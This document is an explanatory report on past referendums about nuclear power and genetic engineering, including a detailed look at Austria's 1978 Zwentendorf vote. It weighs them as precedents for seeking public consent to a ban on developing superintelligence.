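# National referendums on nuclear power and genetic engineering as precedents for popular consent to technology

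## What does it mean to ask the public's permission for a technology?

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on the dangers of powerful new technologies. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, an AI system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system. The prohibition would stay in force until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build the system safely and can keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

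*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an odd mix of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Donald Trump aide Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Institute released the statement on 22 October and counted almost 65,000 signatures that month, according to its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

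The Institute did not specify what would count as strong public buy-in or who would measure it. In a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the Institute's co-founder Max Tegmark compared the scientific condition to the approval of medicines, where a company submits evidence and independent experts weigh the benefits against the harms. He described no such procedure for public buy-in. Tegmark told his opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, that the vagueness was deliberate, because a broad statement shows politicians that people want some restriction, which specialists can then draft. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, also read it as a narrow request rather than a detailed policy.

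The Institute relies on a poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), in which 64 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it has been shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 per cent into 30 per cent who said never and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was safe. (Transformer is a news outlet whose publisher receives donations from the Institute.) The split matters because scientific consensus would not win over the 30 per cent, if they meant what they said. Tegmark's figure, that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, seems to count everyone outside the 5 per cent, including the roughly three in ten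 who gave another answer or none.

Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, as saying that the AI companies never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "we did". But the poll asked only two thousand Americans, who answered after reading a brief description of the terms. Nothing followed from their answers, which is a common weakness of polls as a form of permission. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argued for another approach, a global citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies.

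Several countries have used a more formal method, the referendum, in which the whole electorate votes on a question or a law instead of electing representatives to settle it. Since the 1970s, voters in Austria, Sweden, Italy, Taiwan and elsewhere have voted on nuclear power, and the Swiss have voted on both nuclear power and genetic engineering. If a country can establish buy-in by asking, these votes are the natural cases to study. Experts disagreed about the risks of both technologies, ordinary people could not check the experts' claims for themselves, and any harm would reach people who had never chosen to run the risk. Enough time has also passed to see what governments did with the results.

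### The two technologies

A nuclear power station generates electricity by boiling water to make steam, which turns a turbine. The heat comes from fission, in which neutrons split the nuclei of uranium atoms. Each split releases heat and a few more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Operators keep this chain reaction steady with rods that absorb neutrons.

Pushing the control rods all the way in stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat long afterwards. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape over farmland and towns far from the plant. This happened at Fukushima in 2011. At Chernobyl in 1986, the chain reaction itself ran out of control and the reactor exploded. People who feared such accidents usually also worried about waste, because spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands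 of years and no country had a permanent store for it when the first votes took place.

A genetically modified organism, or GMO, is a plant, animal or microbe whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. The classic method adds a gene from another species. Maize with a certain gene from a soil bacterium, for example, makes its own insecticide. Some people feared that an unfamiliar protein in such food might set off allergies or do harm that took years to show. There were also fears about growing the crops, because pollen can carry their genes to a neighbour's land or a wild relative, and nobody can recall a gene once it has spread. Newer methods, such as gene editing with CRISPR, can change a plant's genes without adding foreign ones, and people now dispute whether the old rules should cover these "new breeding techniques".

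### Who calls the vote, and what the result can do

Two referendums on the same question can differ greatly. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (Council of Europe, 2022) distinguishes referendums by what triggers the vote and by the legal effect of the result.

The result of a binding vote has legal force, so citizens make the decision themselves. An advisory vote, such as Sweden's 1980 vote on nuclear power, leaves the decision with parliament, but it lets citizens tell politicians what they want and makes it awkward for them to do the opposite. Lawyers also recognise an intermediate form, in which the result obliges the government to put a draft law before parliament but does not oblige parliament to pass it.

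Switzerland has the fullest set of ways to trigger a vote. A popular initiative lets citizens write a constitutional amendment and force a vote on it, even if government and parliament would prefer to leave the subject alone. They must collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months, more than the 71,390 that the superintelligence statement drew worldwide. An initiative can change only the constitution, not an ordinary law, according to *Popular initiative* on the government guide ch.ch. This is why reactors and maize become constitutional questions. Years can pass between the signatures and the vote while the government and parliament deliberate. Parliament may answer with a counter-proposal, either a rival constitutional article or an ordinary law that takes effect if the initiative is withdrawn or defeated.

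Swiss voters can use the optional referendum to reject a law that parliament has already passed, but not to rewrite it. According to About Switzerland's *Direct Democracy* (2023), the law goes to a national vote if 50,000 voters sign a request within 100 days of its publication. Voting before the law takes effect helps its opponents, because voters more readily oppose a law not yet in force than one they have seen applied, according to a Venice Commission remark in International IDEA's comparison of electoral rules, *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*. When parliament amends the constitution, a vote follows automatically, without signatures.

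In Italy's abrogative referendum, voters can repeal all or part of a law, sometimes years after parliament passed it, but they cannot replace it. Italian opponents of nuclear power therefore had to look for existing provisions whose repeal would hinder new plants.

### What counts as a majority

Several countries require the winning side in a referendum to meet a further condition besides getting more votes, and the choice of condition can reverse the result.

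Under a turnout quorum, a result counts only if a set share of the electorate takes part; in Italy more than half must. Citizens who stay at home can therefore block a change, even unintentionally. The Venice Commission illustrates this problem with the example of an electorate in which 48 per cent favour a proposal, 5 per cent oppose it and 47 per cent don't intend to vote. With a quorum of half, the opponents lose by 48 to 5 if they vote, because turnout reaches 53 per cent, but they defeat the proposal if they stay at home, because turnout is then only 48 per cent.

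An approval threshold sets a minimum for the yes side alone. In Taiwan, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and the yes votes must come from at least a quarter of everyone entitled to vote. Supporters can change policy even if most of the electorate doesn't vote, but a small, keen minority isn't enough. Opponents gain nothing by staying away, since a no vote hurts the proposal at least as much as an abstention. A proposal can still fail after winning comfortably at the polls. If turnout is 40 per cent and 60 per cent of voters are in favour, the yes side has 24 per cent of the electorate, one point short of the threshold.

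Swiss constitutional amendments need a double majority: a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the country's states. This lets voters in small cantons block a change that the populous ones want. An optional referendum on a law needs only a simple majority, according to International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass*. Campaigners who want to ban a technology through a constitutional initiative therefore face a higher bar than those who want to strike down a law about it.

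The Venice Commission advises against turnout quorums and accepts approval thresholds only for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. It also accepts double majorities in federal states. Switzerland has no turnout quorum. Average turnout there is a little over 40 per cent, according to About Switzerland, so the typical Swiss vote would be void under Italy's quorum.

### Stopping, permitting and researching

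A public vote can be a veto, which stops something that would otherwise go ahead, or an authorisation, which permits something that the law otherwise forbids. You can tell which it is by asking what would happen if nobody voted.

The optional referendum is a veto. A law takes effect unless 50,000 people sign for a vote on it, and citizens' silence is taken as assent. The Italian repeal vote is also a veto, but it comes after the law is in force. An initiative to ban a technology works the same way, and if it fails, the technology keeps the legal status parliament gave it. Rejecting a ban is weaker than giving permission, because some of those who vote no may dislike the technology but think the proposed ban too broad, or trust the regulators to be strict.

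The signatories of the superintelligence statement want the technology prohibited unless the public authorises it, so the people who want it would have to do the persuading. Licensing already puts reactor builders and drug companies in that position, but their permission comes from experts and officials. Voters can occasionally give permission too. If a parliament passes a law to lift a ban and citizens force a referendum on that law, a yes vote permits what was previously illegal. The vote that Euronews reported in *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026) may turn out to be of this kind, since Swiss law currently prohibits new plants.

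A moratorium falls between the two. It is a ban for a fixed period that lapses unless someone renews it, so the burden shifts to the opponents when the period ends. The Future of Life Institute tried this first, calling for a six-month halt to AI training in a March 2023 letter. Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor recalled in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The 2025 statement sets no end date. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, told Hardin that it was not even "a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the statement's scientific condition, but it leaves out the condition of public support. A public that stayed opposed after the scientists were satisfied could keep the prohibition in place permanently.

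It also matters whether a vote concerns the use of a technology or research on it. The votes on nuclear power were about power stations, and a vote against them did not close physics laboratories. The Swiss have voted on both the use of genetic engineering and research on it. A 1998 proposal would have restricted laboratory research, while one in 2005 dealt only with farming. The superintelligence statement is a demand to prohibit development, which begins well before use. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball objected that nobody can find out whether such a system is safe without building large parts of it under controlled conditions, and that a ban would hand this work to a single licensed group. Tegmark answered that the law should leave superintelligence undefined and make companies prove that their systems will not cause particular harms.

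That might be enough for a regulator, but the Council of Europe code requires a referendum question to be clear and answerable with yes or no, and voters must know what each answer would bring about. The Institute has used more than one definition of superintelligence. In the statement, a superintelligence outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin requires only "most". Ball feared that a loose definition would outlaw harmless systems that are better than any human at mathematics, law and programming. A voter who wanted those systems but feared dangerous ones would need to know which a yes vote would ban.

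## Which technologies have been put to a national vote, and which were decided without one?

Eight countries have held national votes on nuclear power since 1978, but only Switzerland has held any on genetic engineering. The table lists these votes up to 28 November 2026. Results are shares of the valid votes, and most percentages are rounded. The latest Taiwanese result is the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), and the turnout comes from Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

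| Date | Country | Question | Kind of vote | Result | Turnout | State of the technology that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1978 | Austria | Allow nuclear power and start the Zwentendorf plant? | Binding, on a law | 50.5% no | 64% | One plant, finished but never started |
| Feb 1979 | Switzerland | Stricter approval of nuclear plants, with a local say? | Popular initiative | 51% no | 50% | Four reactors running or starting up, one under construction |
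| May 1979 | Switzerland | Accept parliament's revised nuclear law? | Optional referendum | 69% yes | 38% | As above |
| Mar 1980 | Sweden | Which of three plans for ending nuclear power? | Advisory | Line 1 18.9%, Line 2 39.1%, Line 3 38.7% | 76% | Six reactors running, six finished or under construction |
| Sep 1984 | Switzerland | No further nuclear plants? | Popular initiative | 55% no | 42% | Five reactors running or starting up |
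| Nov 1987 | Italy | Repeal three provisions that helped nuclear power? | Abrogative | 72–81% yes | 65% | Three plants not yet retired, one under construction |
| Sep 1990 | Switzerland | Ten-year moratorium on new plants? | Popular initiative | 55% yes | 40% | Five reactors running |
| Sep 1990 | Switzerland | Phase out nuclear power? | Popular initiative | 53% no | 40% | As above |
| May 1992 | Switzerland | Constitutional rules for genetic and reproductive technology? | Constitutional amendment by parliament | 74% yes | 39% | Genetic engineering in laboratories, not on farms |
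| Jun 1998 | Switzerland | Ban GM animals, releases of GMOs and some patents? | Popular initiative | 67% no | 41% | As above |
| May 2003 | Switzerland | Phase out nuclear power? | Popular initiative | 66% no | 50% | Five reactors running |
| May 2003 | Switzerland | Renew the moratorium? | Popular initiative | 58% no | 50% | As above |
| Nov 2005 | Switzerland | Five-year moratorium on GM farming? | Popular initiative | 56% yes | 42% | No commercial GM crops |
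| Oct 2008 | Lithuania | Keep the Ignalina plant open for longer? | Advisory, turnout quorum | 91% yes, void | 48% | One reactor running, due to close in 2009 |
| Jun 2011 | Italy | Repeal the law allowing new plants? | Abrogative | 94% yes | 55% | No reactors, new ones planned |
| Oct 2012 | Lithuania | Build a new plant? | Advisory | 65% no | 53% | No reactors, one plant planned |
| Jan 2013 | Bulgaria | Build a new plant? | Citizens' petition, turnout quorum | 61% yes, not binding | 20% | Two reactors running, one plant abandoned half-built |
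| Nov 2016 | Switzerland | Close reactors after 45 years at most? | Popular initiative | 54% no | 45% | Five reactors running |
| May 2017 | Switzerland | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | Optional referendum | 58% yes | 43% | As above |
| Nov 2018 | Taiwan | Repeal the legal deadline for the phase-out? | Citizens' petition, approval threshold | 59% yes | 55% | Reactors closing as their licences expired |
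| Dec 2021 | Taiwan | Start up the mothballed Lungmen plant? | Citizens' petition, approval threshold | 53% no | 41% | Three reactors running |
| Oct 2024 | Kazakhstan | Build a nuclear plant? | Called by the president | 73% yes | 64% | No power reactor since 1999 |
| Aug 2025 | Taiwan | Restart the Maanshan plant? | Called by the legislature, approval threshold | 74% yes, failed | 30% | Last reactor shut three months earlier |
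| Nov 2026 | Taiwan | Use nuclear power and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | Called by the legislature, approval threshold | 62% yes | 63% | No reactors running |

Half of the 24 rows are Swiss votes. The early votes mostly gave citizens a chance to stop or slow nuclear power, but since 2008 every vote outside Italy and Switzerland has been about keeping, building or restarting reactors. More people voted yes than no in six of those eight referendums, but only three of the six results met the legal conditions.

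### The American state votes of 1976

The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot. Seven of them voted on nuclear power in 1976, two years before Austria did. California voted first, on Proposition 15, on 8 June.

Proposition 15 set two conditions for nuclear power. First, victims of a nuclear accident would have to be free to claim full compensation, which federal law capped at a total of $560 million. Second, the state legislature would have to find, by a two-thirds vote, that tests in actual operation had shown the safety systems to work and that operators could store the waste with no reasonable chance of its escaping. If these conditions were not met, existing plants would have to cut their output to 60 per cent of capacity, and after five years by a further 10 per cent a year. In the most extreme case, nobody could have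 started building a plant after June 1979 and the last reactor would have closed by June 1987, according to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The burden of proof would have fallen on the people who wanted to go ahead, as it does in the superintelligence statement.

Supporters called the proposal a safety law, and opponents called it a ban in disguise. The opponents were probably closer to the truth, because Congress had renewed the cap on compensation by an overwhelming majority six months before. But the cap was also awkward for opponents, because supporters asked why the industry insisted on it if a serious accident was so unlikely. Supporters also argued that the public should decide when experts disagree so sharply. Opponents replied that neither the public nor its representatives could understand reactor safety.

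Californians rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5 to 32.5 per cent, according to the certified result in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to campaign against the measure, while its supporters had $1 million. The opponents could spend freely because California's supreme court had just struck down the state's limits on campaign spending. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15* instead attributed the defeat to voters finding the measure too drastic once they had heard about higher bills and lost jobs. The company had a stake in the result because it was building the Diablo Canyon plant at the time, but its explanation is plausible.

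Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed more than 1,000 adults and found that most knew very little about nuclear plants, as the opponents had claimed. But how much people knew had almost no connection with their opinion of nuclear power, so the survey gives no reason to think that better-informed voters would have decided differently.

Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills. Two barred new plants until the federal government approved a technology for reprocessing spent fuel and a way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. Plants already running or well under construction were exempt. Undecided voters may have taken the bills as a reason to reject the stricter ballot measure.

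The two conditions were harder to meet than they looked. No federal agency has ever found that a proven disposal technology exists, and the ban on new plants is still in force, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). California has had the ban for fifty years, although its voters rejected a ban on new plants by two to one. In September 2026 the state took a small step towards reconsidering it with a law that orders an assessment of new nuclear plants. Lisa Calderon, who wrote the law, said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) that "Fifty years ago, California made a choice", but the legislature made that choice, not the voters.

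Proposition 15 might have achieved less if it had passed. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the American constitution, and Congress had made a federal agency responsible for regulating reactor safety. A Stanford study concluded that the initiative would narrowly survive a court challenge, while an industry-supported study concluded that such bans were void. The US Supreme Court upheld the legislature's ban in 1983 after Pacific Gas and Electric challenged it, largely because a state may judge the economics of a power plant, and waste without a disposal site is an economic risk. Proposition 15 was openly about safety, so by that reasoning much of it would probably have been struck down.

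Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington also voted in November 1976. Most of the proposals would have made new plants depend on the legislature's approval, and several also targeted the compensation cap. Colorado's would have required approval by two-thirds of each house, hearings throughout the state and a waiver of the cap, according to the ballot text in the Colorado Secretary of State's *1976 Nov 4 General*. At least in Oregon and Colorado, the proposals were less strict than California's because they would have exempted existing plants. All six failed. In Washington 66.6 per cent voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 325, Two-Thirds Vote for New Nuclear Power Facilities Measure (1976)*, almost the same share as in California.

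Hawaii and Montana then went the other way, and Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot* lists successful measures in both states in 1978. Montanans, who had refused two years earlier to impose extra conditions on nuclear plants, now required voter approval for any proposed plant. Montana has never had a nuclear power plant, and no one ever sought that approval. In 2021 the legislature repealed the requirement without consulting the voters. Other states have also been dropping their bans without a popular vote. In April 2026 New Jersey became the sixth in a decade to repeal a moratorium in full, as Kaufman reported in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*.

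### Lithuania, Bulgaria, Kazakhstan and Slovenia

Lithuania inherited two Soviet reactors at Ignalina, similar in design to Chernobyl's, and had to promise to close them to join the European Union. The first closed in 2004. In October 2008, with the second due to close at the end of the following year, Lithuanians voted on keeping it open for as long as it was technically safe, though no longer than it took to build a replacement. Yes won 91 per cent of the valid votes, but turnout was 48.4 per cent and the law required half. Another 42,000 or so voters would have made the result valid, even if all of them had voted no. The Venice Commission objects to turnout quorums because they can let opponents defeat a proposal by staying home, when voting no would have helped it pass.

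A valid result would probably have changed little, because the accession treaty required Lithuania to close the reactor and the country could not withdraw from that obligation alone. The reactor shut down on 31 December 2009.

In October 2012 Lithuanians voted on the replacement, a plant at Visaginas beside the old one. The government backed the plant, but parliament had agreed to a referendum proposed by the opposition Social Democrats. This time 65 per cent voted no. The choice differed from the one in 2008, when people were defending a plant that already existed and employed people. The new one would have cost about €5 billion, and Fukushima had happened in between. The vote was only advisory, but the governing parties lost a parliamentary election held the same day, and their successors let the project lapse. In 2013 Belarus began building its own nuclear plant close to the border, and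 Lithuanians now live near its reactors without having had a vote on them.

Bulgaria's vote of January 2013 arose from a dispute over Belene, a half-built nuclear plant on the Danube that the centre-right government had abandoned. The opposition Socialists collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The ballot asked only whether Bulgaria should build a new nuclear plant, though the vote was widely understood to be about Belene. Voters who wanted a new reactor at the existing Kozloduy plant but thought Belene a waste of money could not express that view on the ballot. Yes won 61 per cent of the valid votes and carried all 31 electoral districts, but only 20.2 per cent of the electorate took part. A binding result needed a turnout of about 60 per cent, the level of the previous parliamentary election. Because turnout had passed 20 per cent, the law still required parliament to consider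 the question, and a month later parliament voted to leave Belene abandoned.

Kazakhstan held a referendum on building a nuclear power plant on 6 October 2024. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who wanted a plant, had first proposed the vote in 2019. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium, but its only power reactor, on the Caspian coast, closed in 1999. The country suffers power cuts and burns a great deal of coal. Many Kazakhs have a particular reason to fear anything nuclear, because the country was the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. Officially, 71 per cent of all ballots were in favour, or 73 per cent of the valid ones, and turnout was 64 per cent.

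These figures are hard to interpret because Kazakhstan has no free opposition, and police detained opponents of the plant in the weeks before the vote. Support may have been real, given the power cuts, but a referendum can measure support only if opponents can campaign and someone independent can check the count. The ballot also left out the divisive question of which country would build the plant. In June 2025 the government chose Russia's state company Rosatom to lead the work.

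Slovenia's parliament also called an advisory referendum on a second reactor at Krško for 24 November 2024, but cancelled it a month beforehand. Most parties supported the reactor. Critics had objected that the question was leading and that voters did not yet know what the reactor would cost.

### Two votes on human biology

The table omits two votes from the mid-2000s on human embryo research because they weren't strictly about genetic engineering. They did raise a similar question about how far biologists should be free to go, and the two countries' rules produced opposite results.

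In November 2004 the Swiss voted on a law that let researchers take stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The law required the couple's consent, limited the embryos' age to seven days, and banned creating embryos for research. Opponents of abortion and left-wing critics of genetic engineering, who rarely agree, both campaigned for a referendum. The law passed with 66 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 37 per cent. This was close to an authorisation in the sense of the previous section, since voters approved a controversial practice whose legality would otherwise have been uncertain.

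Italy, by contrast, passed a law in 2004 that banned research on embryos and the use of donated eggs or sperm, and limited doctors to three embryos in each round of fertility treatment. Campaigners forced a referendum in June 2005 on repealing parts of it. Italy's Catholic bishops advised people to stay at home, which was a more effective way to block repeal than voting no, because the referendum needed a minimum turnout to be valid. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted, so the result was void, although between 77 and 89 per cent of those who voted, depending on the question, wanted repeal.

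The Italian repeal might still have failed under Swiss rules, which set no quorum, because opponents would then have voted instead of staying home. Italy's Constitutional Court later did much of what the campaigners had wanted. It struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014, but the ban on embryo research survived.

### Countries that decided without a vote

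Germany gave up nuclear power without a referendum. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and made it law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident. On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Voters did have some influence through elections. Two weeks after Fukushima, the Greens won enough seats in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a state government for the first time.

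Denmark never built a nuclear power station. In March 1985 a parliamentary majority that did not include the governing parties instructed the government to plan the country's energy supply without nuclear power. By then, a mass movement had campaigned against reactors for a decade.

France made the opposite choice with even less consultation. In March 1974, after the oil shock, prime minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge programme of reactor building before parliament had debated it. France went on to build more than fifty reactors, which still supply about two-thirds of its electricity. Tens of thousands of opponents demonstrated, but they had no legal way to force a vote.

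The European Union makes the most important decisions on genetic engineering in Europe, and it has no referendums. A group of member governments blocked new approvals of GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004. Since 2015, each member country has been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal.

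The Union's 2026 rules on new breeding techniques exempt gene-edited plants from most of the GMO rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The European Commission proposed the change in 2023, and governments and the European Parliament then negotiated details such as labels and patents. Citizens could lobby their representatives, but they could not collect signatures to force a national vote on the law, as the Swiss can.

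### Did voting change the outcome?

Countries that held referendums often ended up with the same policies as countries that didn't. Austria held one on nuclear power and Denmark did not, and neither country has nuclear power. Italy gave up its reactors after a referendum, and Germany did so after votes in parliament. Switzerland has kept GM crops off its farms since its 2005 vote, but Germany, France, Italy and Austria have also banned them, using their right under EU law. Sweden still runs six reactors, although every option on its 1980 ballot led to an end of nuclear power.

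Countries did not hold these votes at random, so we can't conclude that the votes made no difference. A country can hold a vote only if its constitution allows one. Switzerland fills half the table largely because its citizens can force a vote themselves, while Germany's constitution has almost no provision for national referendums. American states differed in the same way. California had the citizens' initiative and voted, but New Jersey, which lacks it, adopted and repealed its moratorium through ordinary legislation.

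Whether a country holds a vote also depends on how divided its politicians are. Where the main parties agreed, as they largely did in France, leaders had no reason to offer one. In Denmark a majority in parliament was already opposed and could settle the matter itself. But a party that is split over reactors can avoid breaking up by leaving the decision to voters. The Resources magazine article *rule by referendum*, on the American votes of November 1976, pointed out that referendums settle questions which legislators avoid for fear of angering some group of voters. Votes on nuclear power therefore tend to happen in countries that are already divided over it, where the technology might have met opposition anyway. A government that can choose whether to hold a vote may do so only when it expects to win, as Kazakhstan's presumably did.

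Close results avoid part of this problem. In Austria the no side won by 30,068 votes out of 3.2 million. If about 15,000 people had voted the other way, the government would have started the finished plant, as it wanted to, with the same constitution and the same party quarrels. The vote almost certainly decided what happened to that plant in 1978, though a yes might not have survived Chernobyl eight years later. The effect of the vote is this clear in few other rows of the table. In Lithuania a treaty settled the matter in 2008, and the plant that voters rejected in 2012 might have failed anyway for lack of money.

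Counting results also misses what politicians do to head off a vote. California's legislature passed its moratorium less than a week before voters rejected an initiative by two to one. Without that initiative, legislators would have had little reason to hurry, and perhaps none to act. The losing side in California may have done more to keep out new reactors than most of the winning campaigns in the table.

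## Why did Austria vote on a finished nuclear plant, and why has the no lasted?

Austria held the world's first national referendum on nuclear power on 5 November 1978. By then the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, was complete and its fuel had arrived. The government had called the vote because it expected to win, but it lost by about 30,000 votes, and the reactor has never run.

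### How the plant lost its supporters

A conservative People's Party government decided in 1968 to build the plant, and work began in 1972 under the Socialist chancellor Bruno Kreisky. Hardly anyone in politics objected. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, the two big parties, the unions and the employers had agreed on the project among themselves for the sake of growth, jobs and cheap electricity. In the early 1970s more than half the people in the region favoured the plant, and over 30 per cent didn't mind either way.

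The first protests were small and mostly conservative. In 1972 Walter Soyka, an opponent of the plant, came to the planning hearing with more than 900 powers of attorney, and the state police removed him from the hall. A bigger movement grew in Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, where about 20,000 people demonstrated against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border at Rüthi. The Austrian government felt obliged to oppose the Swiss project while building its own reactor. Left-wing groups joined the movement after about 28,000 people occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in south-west Germany in 1975. Later that year the Austrian opponents founded a national organisation.

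The government then unintentionally helped its opponents by holding a series of public debates around the country, starting in autumn 1976. It assumed that people feared nuclear power because they knew too little about it. Experts expected an undecided audience, but opponents filled the halls and loudly criticized them. The media reported how ordinary citizens, including young women, contradicted professors. By January 1978 the protests were so strong that the fuel had to come in by helicopter.

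The People's Party, by now in opposition, had meanwhile withdrawn its support. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an exhibition text from the House of Austrian History (hdgö), dates this to 1977. The final break came in the summer of 1978, when the party's leader, Josef Taus, abandoned talks with Kreisky. The party still supported nuclear power in principle, but now said that safety came first and that the safety questions were unsettled. This position suited both its industrial wing and its sceptics. Bayer thinks the party was copying the Swedish opposition, which had made nuclear power a central election issue in 1976.

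Kreisky had a majority in parliament and could have gone ahead alone, but he didn't want sole responsibility for a plant that his opponents had started. Anti-nuclear activists, the Socialist youth organisation and the industrialists' federation had all suggested a referendum, but he had always refused. He changed his mind while recovering from an operation in hospital. *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (Martinovsky, 2012) reprints the recollections of Heinz Fischer, a leading Socialist deputy who visited Kreisky there. Kreisky thought it would be wrong to throw away billions of schillings, but also wrong to force the plant through and let the People's Party escape its share of the blame. He said that a majority would certainly vote yes and that the People's Party would have to accept it. Polls at the time put support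 at about 60 per cent.

### A law written for the vote

Fischer pointed out a legal difficulty. An Austrian referendum is binding, but it can only decide whether a law that parliament has passed should take effect, and Zwentendorf needed permits from officials, not a law. Kreisky answered that parliament passed laws on all sorts of nonsense and could surely invent one for something this important.

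The first paragraph of the Socialists' bill required permission by federal law, on top of the usual permits, to start up any nuclear plant. The second gave Zwentendorf that permission. The third put health, safety and the environment first, although existing radiation law already covered most of this.

A yes vote would bring both the new requirement for permission and the permission itself into force, so the plant could start. A no vote would bring in neither and leave the law unchanged. Heinrich Neisser and Fritz Windhager therefore concluded before the vote that a no would not by itself create a legal obstacle to starting the plant. The ballot looked like an authorisation, but parliament had created the need for permission only so that it could ask voters for it.

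Alois Mock of the People's Party also objected that the government was disguising an administrative decision as a law. The constitutional lawyer Manfred Welan argued that the ballot combined two questions, because a voter might accept nuclear power in general but reject this plant on this site. Opponents of Zwentendorf did attack the site itself, using posters to warn of earthquakes and the impossibility of evacuating Vienna.

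The lower house of parliament passed the bill on 28 June 1978. The opposition voted against it, but all three parties agreed to hold the referendum. The upper house objected on 6 July, and the lower house overrode the objection the next day. The ballot therefore asked whether the law of 7 July 1978 "on the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Austria" should take effect, with the start-up of Zwentendorf mentioned in brackets.

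### A majority made in Vorarlberg

The no side won 50.47 per cent of the valid votes on a turnout of 64 per cent. The final count, which Bayer gives by province, was 1,606,777 against and 1,576,709 in favour, a margin of 30,068. Some accounts still use the figures the interior minister announced on the evening of the vote, which were 1,606,308 against and 1,576,839 in favour, a margin of 29,469. A little under a third of the electorate voted for each side. The table combines the final count with the turnout figures in Martinovsky.

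| Province | Yes votes | No votes | No share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 19,731 | 107,048 | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Tyrol | 53,357 | 102,803 | 65.8% | 44.5% |
| Salzburg | 71,576 | 93,947 | 56.8% | 61.0% |
| Upper Austria | 254,337 | 283,628 | 52.7% | 68.0% |
| Lower Austria | 341,831 | 330,323 | 49.1% | 71.8% |
| Styria | 238,851 | 213,572 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Carinthia | 117,841 | 100,070 | 45.9% | 63.0% |
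| Vienna | 404,808 | 325,379 | 44.6% | 63.7% |
| Burgenland | 74,377 | 50,007 | 40.2% | 68.0% |

Vorarlberg cast only 4 per cent of the valid votes, but the no side led there by 87,317 votes. Vienna, with nearly six times as many votes, gave the yes side a lead of 79,429. Without Vorarlberg, Austria would have approved the plant by 57,249 votes. Vorarlberg is about as far from Zwentendorf as anywhere in Austria. Its voters had spent years arguing about Rüthi, and the province's biggest newspaper had opposed nuclear power throughout the decade.

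The people closest to the plant were divided. Zwentendorf, which had benefited from the construction, voted 56 per cent yes, but the nearby town of Tulln voted 63 per cent no. Within Vienna the vote largely followed party lines. The working-class district of Simmering voted 68 per cent yes, and the well-off inner city voted 72 per cent no.

### Did people vote on Kreisky?

Shortly before the vote, as the polls worsened, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* quotes him as saying "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign" and reports that he added that defeat would not leave him unaffected. According to a popular explanation of the result, People's Party supporters who had nothing against the reactor then voted no to get rid of the chancellor.

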